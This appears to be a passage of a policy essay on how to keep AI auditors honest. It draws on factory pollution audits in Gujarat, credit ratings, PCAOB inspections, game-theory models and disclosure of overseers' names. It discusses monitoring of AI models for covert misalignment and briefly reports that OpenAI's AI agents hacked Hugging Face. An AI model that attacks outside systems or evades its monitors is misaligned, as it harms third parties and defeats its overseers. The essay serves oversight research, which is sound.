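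Records can also carry useful information. In Olken's Indonesian villages, those with better paperwork scores had less money missing, by about 5.5 percentage points for each standard deviation in the score. The auditors' scores for the physical state of the roads did not predict the missing money. But officials there had little reason to write records for a later trial. Once reviewers punish gaps in the file, overseers will learn to fill them, and an auditor could describe a weak test in detail without running a stronger one. Reviewers would have to repeat some of the tests, much as Olken's team dug up the roads.

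A reviewer who knows the outcome also finds it hard to ignore. In experiments by the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey (1988), people rated a medical decision as worse when they learned it had turned out badly, even though the doctor had known the same facts in either case. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose starting a review after a serious adverse outcome or a credible sign that the process had failed. Most reviewers would therefore already know of a disaster or complaint, and overseers might still avoid the kinds of decisions that tend to lead to one.

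An agency could reduce this problem by also reviewing a random sample of decisions, including favourable reports on models that have caused no harm. If reviewers examined one report in four and recognised 80% of the soft ones they examined, q would be 0.2, and a stake of $1 million would again be enough to deter a $200,000 breach. An overseer who approved everything to avoid complaints would face the same scrutiny as one who objected. The sample would need to be large enough for overseers to take it seriously, and reviewers would need access to the developer's unredacted records.

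## Do auditors paid by AI companies report truthfully?

An AI auditor can depend on a developer for fees and for access, meaning permission to test unreleased models, read internal records and question staff. Without access, an auditor has little to report, even if someone else pays the fees. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wonders what evaluators avoid saying so that developers will give them access again.

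Some evaluators risk losing access to a developer's models but not payment. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies whether humans could lose control of AI, has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, but it has accepted free use of their models and could lose its access to them.

We can tell whether auditors soften their reports only if someone without the same incentives repeats their measurements. Nobody has done this systematically for frontier AI, but economists did it for factory pollution in India.

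### Factory audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered the state's highly polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid a private auditor, who visited three times a year, sampled the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the factory and the state pollution regulator. On paper, the rules on auditors were strict. The regulator recertified each audit team every two years, a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certification for filing a false report.

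A proper audit of a textile plant would have cost around 40,000 rupees, but factories paid about 24,000 (roughly $480) on average. At that price, many auditors were evidently skipping some of the samples.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator. It covered all 473 factories in two industrial regions that had to submit audits from private firms. The economists left 240 of them under the old system and moved 233, chosen at random, to a new one with four changes:

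- The economists assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and always without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the repeat measurements got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

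Near the end of the second year, the economists also sent the colleges to a sample of factories under the old system, without telling the auditors there.

| | Factory chooses and pays the auditor | Random assignment and central payment |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Soot and dust readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
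| Soot and dust readings just under the limit, according to the repeat measurements | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for soot and dust, while the colleges found that 59% did. "Just under" in the table means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Readings in that range made a factory look compliant without being suspiciously low. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though auditors still reported too many readings in that range.

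Several auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time. The same firm reported readings as legal 18 percentage points less often at factories in the new system than at factories in the old one. The improvement therefore came from the incentives, not from more honest firms joining the new system.

Factories in the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average about six months after the last audits. Most of the fall was in wastewater and at the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, probably because the factories that cleaned up had started far above it. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system account for part of the estimated difference, and limiting their influence reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Factories had good reason to fear an honest report, since the regulator had cut off the utilities of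 about 10% of them in the year before the experiment. Without such penalties, better audits might have made the reports more accurate without reducing pollution.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every factory in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had its own effect. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If nobody repeated the measurements, factories could still make secret side payments to auditors, even with higher pay from a central fund. Repeat measurements would deter less if factories still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still win business. An auditor assigned at random still couldn't do the work if the fee were too low to cover it.

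These changes would be harder to copy for frontier AI than for factory pollution. A second team could rerun an evaluator's tests on a saved copy of the same model, much as the colleges repeated the readings, but it would be harder to repeat a judgement about whether a developer's managers take warnings seriously. Gujarat also had dozens of auditing firms that could do roughly the same work, while only a few organisations can evaluate frontier models, and they specialise in different methods.

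### Credit ratings, car tests and accounting audits

Studies of other industries support the view that auditors respond to whoever chooses and pays them. The rating agency Standard & Poor's charged investors for its corporate bond ratings until 1974, when it began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared its ratings with those of Moody's, which already charged issuers. Standard & Poor's had rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did, but after the switch its ratings rose to the same level. The rise was concentrated in bonds with higher expected fees or weaker credit.

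According to Duflo and colleagues, Griffin and Tang (2011) found that, within a single rating agency, the team monitoring complex debt packages after their sale judged them more accurately than the more business-oriented team that produced the ratings. The agency evidently had the expertise to rate the packages better. Similarly, greater skill among AI evaluators will not help if the skilled ones have a reason to withhold their honest judgment.

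Car owners can shop for leniency too. Hubbard (2002) studied emissions tests at private garages in California and found that drivers were 30% more likely to return to a garage that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. Bennett and colleagues (2013) examined 28 million vehicle tests at more than 11,000 garages and found that garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. Competition encouraged garages to give customers the pass they wanted, even though the public wanted an accurate test.

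After the fraud at the energy company Enron, the US Congress still let companies choose and pay their auditors, but in 2002 it created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditing firms. The board can fine firms and bar them from auditing companies listed in the United States. Those companies and brokers fund the board through fees, so it doesn't have to win business from anyone.

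Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with others it couldn't because their governments refused to let inspectors in. Auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might go out of business and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. The two groups came from different countries, so other differences could explain part of the gap. Even with inspections in place, PCAOB inspectors still found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024, although they deliberately pick many of the riskier audits.

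An inspection works best when the auditor doesn't know which files the inspectors will open. Staff at the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect and improved the files before the inspections. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, fined the firm $50 million in 2019.

In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board and give its work to the SEC. The board survived because the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the measure didn't belong in a budget bill. But the SEC then cut the board's budget and appointed a new chair in January 2026.

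### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The newest arrangements give evaluators much more access than an ordinary contract would. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems since October 2026. They have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except that they may not see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

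Anthropic plans three levels of access for evaluators. Those at the lowest level investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level see more and may publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR is at the highest level and has similar publication rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit, is at the lowest level. It checked the chapter on biological and chemical weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the review, which gives SecureBio a reason to be agreeable.

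OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and ask whether existing safeguards would notice.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results.
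- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of whether its models behave as intended.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings.

Apollo has published its terms, which the AI newsletter writer thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable.

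| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six, with access like that of an internal risk team | Six, for four months |
| Scope | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | Four agreed claims, for particular models and periods |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports, with Apollo's own conclusions |
| Redactions | Narrowly defined; METR may question them publicly | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion; Apollo may explain the effect |
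| What employees tell the evaluator | METR has proposed private interviews with staff | Publishable only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo confirms it independently |

The last row could matter a lot. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager switched off a monitoring system for a weekend. If the logs don't show it and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can't publish the claim. Apollo can publish that OpenAI declined, which gives OpenAI some reason not to refuse unreasonably. The rule also protects OpenAI from false rumours, since an engineer could be mistaken.

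Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the assessors aren't allowed to read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that Apollo must involve the company before having a substantive conversation with any employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. It also says it expects the relationships to deepen, so an evaluator who hopes for that has something to lose by annoying the company.

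### Can an embedded evaluator publish bad news?

METR has reported truthfully at least once. On 20 October 2026, five days after Anthropic announced the new access, METR published a review of the company's latest risk report. Anthropic had claimed that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals their developers didn't intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mostly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, METR also judged the company's monitoring to be weaker than the public evidence suggested.

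A reviewer trying to please the company would be unlikely to have written this, and METR doesn't seem to have suffered for it. OpenAI signed its agreement with METR the following month, even though METR had also helped reveal how serious an attack by OpenAI's own AI agents had been. A continuing relationship can also improve the company's work. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report in May and then updated its review to account for changes Anthropic planned to make.

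The October review is still weak evidence about AI auditors in general. METR doesn't depend on developers' fees, and because it is the best-known evaluator in the field, a company that expelled it would attract bad publicity. A small firm with two clients has neither protection. The review was also easy for Anthropic to accept, because METR agreed that the overall risk was low. A finding that delayed a valuable release would be a harder test. Published criticism also doesn't show how much criticism evaluators have left out. In Gujarat, only the repeat measurements revealed how much auditors had left out.

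Redactions make the omissions harder to spot. In November METR published a separate study, which found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that some of the findings behind its conclusions about risk had been redacted. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says "We redacted a lot" and accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details were commercially sensitive and would have shown other companies how to speed up.

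That is a serious reason, and the same secrecy would be necessary if METR were entirely independent of Anthropic. But readers have to take METR's conclusions largely on trust, as they would have to with a less trustworthy evaluator. A second evaluator with equal access could check the redacted evidence without publishing it. Similarly, the signatories of September's letter on standards for evaluators urged developers to admit several groups and give each the same access as the company's own safety staff.

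### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators depend on employees as well as managers, because employees know which records evaluators should ask for. In summer 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, examine its internal records of the attack. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

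Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which he says that OpenAI gave one reason for firing him, the way he had communicated with METR, and put nothing in writing. Korbak believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor how its AI agents reason. Balesni says that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property.

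OpenAI rejects this account. It says an investigation found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust that went beyond what the three had described, according to a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It also says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and remains committed to outside assessors. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reported that the alleged violations included sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

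OpenAI has not published the evidence, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Either way, employees who see a colleague lose a job after dealing with an evaluator, and don't know what the colleague did wrong, may say less to the next evaluator. A written rule on what staff may share would reduce that fear. OpenAI's list of approved employees reduces it somewhat for the people on the list, but probably discourages everyone else from talking to evaluators.

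### What the independence rules leave out

The US laws described earlier restrict an auditor's ties to the client. They would stop a developer from paying an auditor a bonus for a clean report. In California, they would also stop an engineer from certifying a safeguard that he or she had worked on for the developer in the previous 12 months.

They do not stop the developer from choosing a different auditor next year. A flat fee of $500,000 doesn't depend on this audit's findings, but the auditor's chance of earning another $500,000 next year might. Gujarat's rules had the same gap, and its safeguards against long relationships with one client did little to close it.

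Legislators could also require auditors to send their reports to the government and the developer at the same time, so that the developer could not bargain over the final text before officials saw it. Illinois instead has the developer send officials a redacted report. However, Gujarat's auditors already sent their reports to both the factory and the regulator, and still reported false readings. Simultaneous delivery protects a candid report from later editing, but most of the distortion in Gujarat happened before the auditors wrote anything down.

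Requiring more audits could make this worse. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that companies tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law, and that assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan thinks voluntary testing is more likely to be a performance for the public, and that strong legal requirements can prevent this. Evidence from Gujarat partly supports both views, since its mandatory audits were close to worthless under the old system but useful under the new one.

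### Paying auditors from a common pool

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants companies and governments to pool money and pay evaluators from it. The pool would work like the central fund in Gujarat, and an evaluator would no longer lose income when a developer disliked its report. Anthropic has endorsed the idea.

The best objection to a pool is that it wouldn't secure access for evaluators. METR already works without developers' fees, but it still enters Anthropic's offices by invitation. To end that dependence, someone other than the developer would have to choose the evaluator, and the developer would have to admit whoever was chosen. Random assignment would be the cleanest way to choose, but it could send specialists in a model's inner workings to inspect a company's management. The pool's managers could instead draw at random from a list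 of groups qualified for each task, if the lists were long enough to give the managers a real choice of groups. Every evaluator would also have to please the same client, the pool's managers.

They would also have to decide what to pay for. Paying a bounty only to evaluators who catch dangerous conduct can prevent a sound market for audits from forming, even though it seems efficient because no money goes to evaluators who catch nothing. *Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024) shows how this can happen using evolutionary game theory, in which players mostly copy others who are doing better and occasionally try something new.

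An auditor in the model first decides whether to invest in good tests. One that invests ends up with a loss of 1 but catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, while one that doesn't invest breaks even and never catches an unsafe company. The government can't tell the two kinds of auditor apart, but each company sees which kind it has before deciding how to behave.

Two companies then race to develop a new AI capability worth 100. If both work safely, each wins half the time and spends 1 on safety, for an average of 49. A company that skips safety works 1.5 times as fast but has a 60% chance of a disaster that destroys its winnings. Against a safe rival, it averages 0.4 × 1.5 × 100, or 60. Skipping safety is therefore tempting when the auditing is poor, but if both companies skip it, they average 30 each.

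Under a good auditor, an unsafe company escapes detection 40% of the time, which contributes 0.4 × 60, or 24. When the auditor catches it, the company has to slow to half the safe speed and then wins only a third of the time, which adds 20. The total of 44 is less than the 49 from working safely, so companies learn to be safe under a good auditor and unsafe under a poor one.

The auditor's income depends on how the government pays it. The table compares a bounty of 1.2 each time an auditor catches unsafe conduct with a payment of 1.2 that every auditor receives in advance but must return if it missed unsafe conduct.

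| Companies' behaviour | Bounty: good auditor | Bounty: poor auditor | Returnable payment: good auditor | Returnable payment: poor auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a good auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Under the bounty, a poor auditor earns more than a good one in every row. A larger bounty doesn't solve the problem. With a bounty of 3, a good auditor facing companies that are always unsafe would earn −1 + 0.6 × 3, or 0.8. But once companies see that the auditor is good, they start to behave safely, so it catches nothing and earns −1 again. It then has a reason to stop investing, after which the companies can return to unsafe work. In Bova's simulations with 50 auditors and 50 companies, the bounty produced almost no good auditors, and companies were about as unsafe as they would have been without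 audits.

The returnable payment rewards an auditor for deterring unsafe conduct as well as for finding it. In the bottom row, a good auditor earns 0.2 and a poor one nothing, so auditors learn to invest. But some auditors still become complacent when companies have been safe for a while, because a poor auditor then earns 1.2 and a good one only 0.2. If companies are unsafe whatever the auditor does, good auditors lose money, so a market that starts badly improves slowly. A very large payment would keep more auditors alert, but those auditors would also slow down projects whose benefits justified the risk.

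Gujarat's accuracy bonus resembled the returnable payment more than the bounty, because an auditor could earn as much for correctly reporting a clean factory as for correctly reporting a dirty one. An AI evaluator's reputation might work more like a bounty. If developers and donors mostly support evaluators who have exposed something dramatic, a group that keeps a company honest for five years and finds nothing will struggle to raise money. Bova points out that auditors who earn more for finding problems may also exaggerate them.

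The model makes the government's task look easy because it assumes that officials always find out when an auditor has missed unsafe conduct. If they find out only one time in ten, a poor auditor keeps the payment nine times in ten, and the payment has to exceed 10, instead of 1, to make investing in good tests worthwhile. The benefits also shrink when there are about ten companies instead of 50, and there are fewer than ten at the frontier.

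### Inspecting the auditors

Somebody therefore has to look for what auditors miss. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. The government would have final approval of its standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Brundage and colleagues also want disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and standard contract terms so that companies can't shop for a favourable auditor. The 48 co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, so some of the people the body would inspect helped propose it.

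The law professor Gabriel Weil makes the strongest objection to this kind of supervision in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026). Governments turn to private auditors for expertise they lack, but they need the same expertise to judge the auditors' technical work, along with enough independence to resist powerful companies. A government with both could do much of the auditing itself.

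The objection is weaker if the body only checks a sample. Gujarat's engineering colleges repeated one reading in five, and a few dozen experts could similarly rerun part of each AI evaluator's tests. They would still need access to the developer's systems, which only a law could guarantee. They would also need political protection, as the attempt to abolish the PCAOB shows.

### Licensed private regulators

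The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield would give private firms a larger role. In her "regulatory markets", the government sets safety outcomes and licenses private regulators, which compete to achieve them. Every developer must hire one. The regulators can write and update detailed rules faster than a legislature could, and the government can revoke the licence of any that falls short. The FRONTIER Act's IVOs follow part of this plan. Weil reports that Connecticut has gone further than other states with a pilot scheme under which officials may approve up to five IVOs, whose certificates would help a company in court without fully protecting it.

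Weil argues that competition, which is meant to improve the regulators, makes them more lenient when developers choose among them, as it did with the credit rating agencies. Hadfield answers that the government would judge regulators by outcomes, so a lenient one would lose its licence when its clients caused harm. This could work for frequent harms such as fraud or leaks of personal data, but it would not work for rare catastrophes, because a careless regulator and a careful one could have identical records for decades.

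### Making insurers pay for mistakes

Weil proposes replacing auditors with insurers. Developers would have to carry liability insurance that paid out when their AI harmed someone. An insurer that underestimated a developer's risk would charge too little and lose money on claims, while one that overestimated it would charge too much and lose the client. Insurers could hire the same specialists an IVO would, or pay an outside firm to evaluate developers. The government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay claims, but it wouldn't have to decide which models were safe.

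Underwriters Laboratories, whose mark appears on billions of electrical goods, began in 1894 with backing from fire insurers, who lost money when faulty wiring burned down buildings. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, and Weil thinks this works because a faulty toaster usually hurts the people who bought it. But many victims of an AI-enabled cyberattack would never have bought anything from the developer, so the developer's customers have less reason to insist on a strict test.

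Weil accepts that insurance fails for the largest risks, because an insurer can't lose more than it has. The catastrophe in the earlier comparison of two auditors would cause a loss of $2 trillion and has a 0.5% chance of happening each year, so the expected loss is $10 billion a year. An insurer with $20 billion in capital would go bankrupt if the catastrophe happened, so its own expected loss is only 0.5% of $20 billion, or $100 million a year. The premium would reflect about a hundredth of the total expected loss, and the insurer would have little more reason than a paid auditor to look for the rest of the risk. Some insurers have already asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from ordinary policies, which suggests that they would not want to cover even the part they could pay for.

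Weil replies that most precautions against ordinary losses, such as better security and closer monitoring of AI agents, also make catastrophes less likely. That seems right for an escaped agent that steals data, but less so for a model that behaves well until it is capable of much greater harm. For those risks, Weil would require insurers to disclose their assessments and hold them liable for false ones. Developers could also share the cost of any catastrophe that one of them caused, as American nuclear operators do after a reactor accident. Each would then have a financial reason to watch its rivals, although a loss of $2 trillion could bankrupt several at once.

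Weil also suggests that courts award punitive damages after a near miss, based on the harm the catastrophe would have caused. A developer would then pay for recklessness while it still had the money. But a court can punish only the near misses it hears about, and the people best placed to report them are the developer's employees and the evaluators it gives access to.

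## Should overseers be named or anonymous?

An evaluator who reports a near miss inside a frontier developer may want to stay anonymous, because the developer could refuse to let them back in. But an overseer whose name is on a report has more to lose by softening it. Naming overseers also helps outsiders notice conflicts of interest, such as when a lead auditor worked for the developer last year.

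An overseer can be anonymous to some people and known to others. Scientific journals, for example, usually hide reviewers' names from a paper's author, but the editor knows who they are. A reviewer can criticise a powerful professor without fear, and the editor can stop using reviewers who do careless work. Four audiences matter for an AI overseer.

| Audience | Good use of a name | Bad use of a name |
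|---|---|---|
| The public, including rival auditors | Comparing a person's reports over time; spotting conflicts of interest | Threats and harassment |
| The developer | Objecting to an auditor who has a grudge or works for a competitor | Refusing access, or offering a job in return for a soft report |
| The overseer's superiors | Correcting or dismissing someone who works badly | Punishing someone who won't drop a case |
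| A disciplinary body, such as the agency that will run California's registry | Investigating a breach and removing the person responsible | Little, unless the industry has captured the body |

Secrecy can also make bribery harder. If three evaluators decide by a secret majority vote, a developer that bribes one of them can't check whether that person voted as promised. But it is just as hard for an outsider to find out who voted for a bad decision.

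### Accountants who sign their audits

The best evidence on naming comes from financial auditing, where a senior accountant called the engagement partner leads each audit. In 2009 the PCAOB, which inspects US accounting firms, suggested that partners sign audit reports in their own names as well as the firm's. It argued that signing would make partners feel more responsible and let investors look up a partner's record. The firms replied that partners already had reason to be careful, because of their reputations and the PCAOB's inspections. They expected naming to bring more lawsuits, which would lead partners to do unnecessary work to protect themselves.

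*What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li and colleagues, 2019) reports that the argument over naming audit partners ended in a compromise. Since 31 January 2017, audit firms have had to name the partner in a separate form on the PCAOB's website within 35 days of the audit report's filing. The report itself still carries only the firm's signature.

British audit partners have had to sign audit reports in their own names for financial years ending in April 2009 or later. *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013) compared British companies before and after the change, and with matched companies in the United States and elsewhere in Europe. One measure was abnormal accruals, the part of a company's profit that rests on accounting estimates and that a statistical model can't explain. Large abnormal accruals often mean that managers have adjusted the figures.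 In the first year of signatures, abnormal accruals fell, fewer companies met an earnings threshold, auditors objected to accounts more often, and audit fees rose.

The American results were much weaker. When Cunningham and colleagues compared the same companies before and after naming, audits improved on two measures and got worse on a third. Other things may also have changed in 2017, so they used comparison groups, including companies that had already identified their partners in online records of shareholder meetings. If naming works, audits should have improved more at companies whose partners had been unknown. They found no significant difference on eight of nine measures. The exception was that companies recognised bad news in their accounts sooner. In *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019) reported better audits in the first year, but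 they compared audits over time without a separate control group.

The American result is evidence against an effect as large as Britain's. In Britain, abnormal accruals fell by 0.041 relative to the comparison companies, or about 4% of a company's assets. In the United States, the 95% confidence interval for the same kind of comparison ran from a fall of 0.019 to a rise of 0.014, so even the largest fall in that range is less than half the British one.

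Cunningham and colleagues offer two explanations but can't separate them. The first is that British partners sign the report, while American partners are only named on a form that few people read, and signing may make people feel more responsible. The second is that naming American partners added little because they were already under heavy pressure from PCAOB inspections and from shareholder class actions, which Britain did not allow.

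A Dutch signature rule fits neither explanation well. Dutch partners sign personally and face less litigation than American ones, but Cunningham and colleagues note that the rule brought no substantial change in audit quality. The British rule also took effect during the financial crisis, when many auditors were becoming more careful anyway. Comparing matched companies should remove much of that influence, but perhaps not all, so I would treat the British effect as an upper estimate of what a signature can do.

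Naming also seems to have made some American auditors over-cautious. *U.S. Audit partner identification and auditor reporting* (2022) found that after partners were named, auditors warned more often that a client might go out of business, and more of these warnings were false alarms. Investors often blame an auditor for a bankruptcy that came without warning, so a named partner has a reason to warn just in case.

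### What a name is worth once it has a history

A name on a first report gives readers little information, because they have nothing to compare it with. Aobdia, Castellani and Richardson (*Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) studied what happened later, when one of an audit partner's clients had to correct its published accounts. The share prices of the partner's other clients fell by 0.86 percentage points more than those of other companies that the correction affected. For a client worth $1 billion, that is an extra loss of $8.6 million. The fall was larger when the correction was more serious. Aobdia advises the PCAOB, which wrote the naming rule, but the finding makes sense. Shareholders who lose money because of their auditor's other work have a reason to want a different auditor.

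Hiding names can also harm innocent colleagues. When KPMG staff obtained the PCAOB's confidential inspection plans, the firm withheld the names of the partners involved. *Is Audit Partner Identification Useful?* (2023) explains that investors then couldn't tell whether a company's audit partner had left because of the scandal or in a routine rotation. A partner who had done nothing wrong could be suspected as much as one KPMG had dismissed.

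AI auditing has no close equivalent of corrected financial accounts. The nearest thing in the FRONTIER Act is the supplemental report that an IVO must submit when an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. But the U.S. House text requires developers to publish only the regular assessment reports, so the public could learn who signed a favourable report without learning that the IVO had later withdrawn it.

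### Why watching decisions can make them worse

Naming looks mildly useful so far, but *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005), by the economist Andrea Prat, showed how it can backfire. Observing the results of experts' decisions usually encourages good work, but observing the decisions themselves can lead experts to ignore what they know and do what observers expect of a capable expert.

Suppose half of all AI evaluators are excellent and half are ordinary, and nobody, including the evaluators, knows which are which. Each evaluator cares only about looking excellent. Half of the models they test are dangerous. Excellent evaluators notice a danger sign in 60% of dangerous models and never see one in a safe model. Ordinary evaluators notice one in 50% of dangerous models, but also think they see one in 30% of safe models. These numbers are invented.

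When an evaluator sees a danger sign, the model is dangerous 79% of the time, so the evaluator should report it. If readers learn only whether the evaluator was right, they will put the chance that the evaluator is excellent at 57% after a correct verdict and 33% after a wrong one. Being right is therefore best for the evaluator's reputation, so the evaluator reports the sign.

Now suppose that readers also see the verdict. If they expect evaluators to report what they find, they will judge as follows.

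| Evaluator's verdict | Chance of being excellent if the model was dangerous | Chance of being excellent if the model was safe |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 55% | 0% |
| Safe | 44% | 59% |

Only ordinary evaluators raise false alarms, so a single one proves that an evaluator is ordinary. Missing a danger hurts an evaluator's rating less, because excellent evaluators often miss dangers too. An evaluator who has seen a danger sign can expect an average rating of 43% after reporting it and 48% after keeping quiet, so they keep quiet even though they think the model is probably dangerous. If everyone reasons this way, every model gets a favourable report and the reports become useless.

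Trying to guess what a clever person would say can also push an evaluator the other way. If people think the best evaluators find dramatic problems, an evaluator who sees nothing wrong has a reason to invent one.

Prat's remedy is to disclose results but hide decisions. A disciplinary body could publish each evaluator's accuracy score without revealing who reached which verdict. This works only if somebody eventually learns whether each model was dangerous. For rare catastrophes, that may take decades, and until then readers can judge an evaluator only by the verdict. In the example, they would rate an evaluator at 43% after a verdict of "dangerous" and 54% after "safe", so the temptation to keep quiet would be even stronger. Repeating a sample of tests, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, would supply some of the missing results.

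### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

Prat later helped test the theory on the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. Its staff had long taped the meetings to help write the minutes, and most members believed the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the Federal Reserve revealed that it had kept transcripts. It soon agreed to publish them, with speakers' names, after a five-year delay.

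Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, analysed the transcripts of about 150 meetings chaired by Alan Greenspan. They used software that sorts statements into topics by which words tend to appear together. They compared new members with long-serving ones to separate the effect of publishing the transcripts from other changes. New members have more of a reputation to build, so publication should have affected them more.

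They found that the change led new members to prepare more thoroughly, covering more topics and citing more figures when they described the economy, but also to take less part in the debate over what to do. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage had similarly found in 2008 that members voiced less disagreement with Greenspan's proposals after the change.

To judge which effect mattered more, Hansen and colleagues measured influence, meaning how well a member's choice of topics predicted what others later discussed. New members became more influential after 1993, which suggests that the better preparation outweighed the conformity. However, a member can gain influence without improving the committee's decisions, for example by giving a well-prepared speech that avoids the awkward question. The five-year delay also softened the change, since members would probably have been more guarded if their remarks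 were to appear the next morning.

For AI oversight, the result suggests keeping a full record of who argued what but delaying its publication. Knowing that someone may later read the record can encourage evaluators to prepare, and the delay gives them some freedom to disagree.

### Judges without faces in Peru

Peru took anonymity much further. The Shining Path guerrillas were threatening and killing judges, and in 1992 President Alberto Fujimori's government created terrorism courts with anonymous judges. They sat behind one-way glass and spoke through microphones that distorted their voices. Colombia had introduced a similar system the year before, after drug traffickers murdered many judges.

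Peru abolished its system of anonymous judges in 1997. Roughly 500 people wrongly accused of terrorism, many of them already convicted, later received pardons or similar relief. In *Castillo Petruzzi v. Peru* (1999), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that four Chileans whom anonymous military judges had sentenced to life in prison for treason had received an unfair trial, partly because they couldn't find out whether a judge was competent or had a conflict of interest.

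Anonymity was only one cause of the wrongful convictions. The same decrees barred defence lawyers from questioning the police and soldiers who had gathered the evidence, and trials were extremely short. But anonymity made these other faults harder to correct. Defendants and the press didn't know who the judges were, but the state that employed them did, so a judge who wanted to acquit was protected from the guerrillas but not from the government.

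An AI regulator could make a similar mistake by withholding its evaluators' names from the public for their safety while political appointees could still see who had reached which finding. The evaluators would remain exposed to their superiors and lose the support of outsiders who might defend them.

### The judicial trilemma

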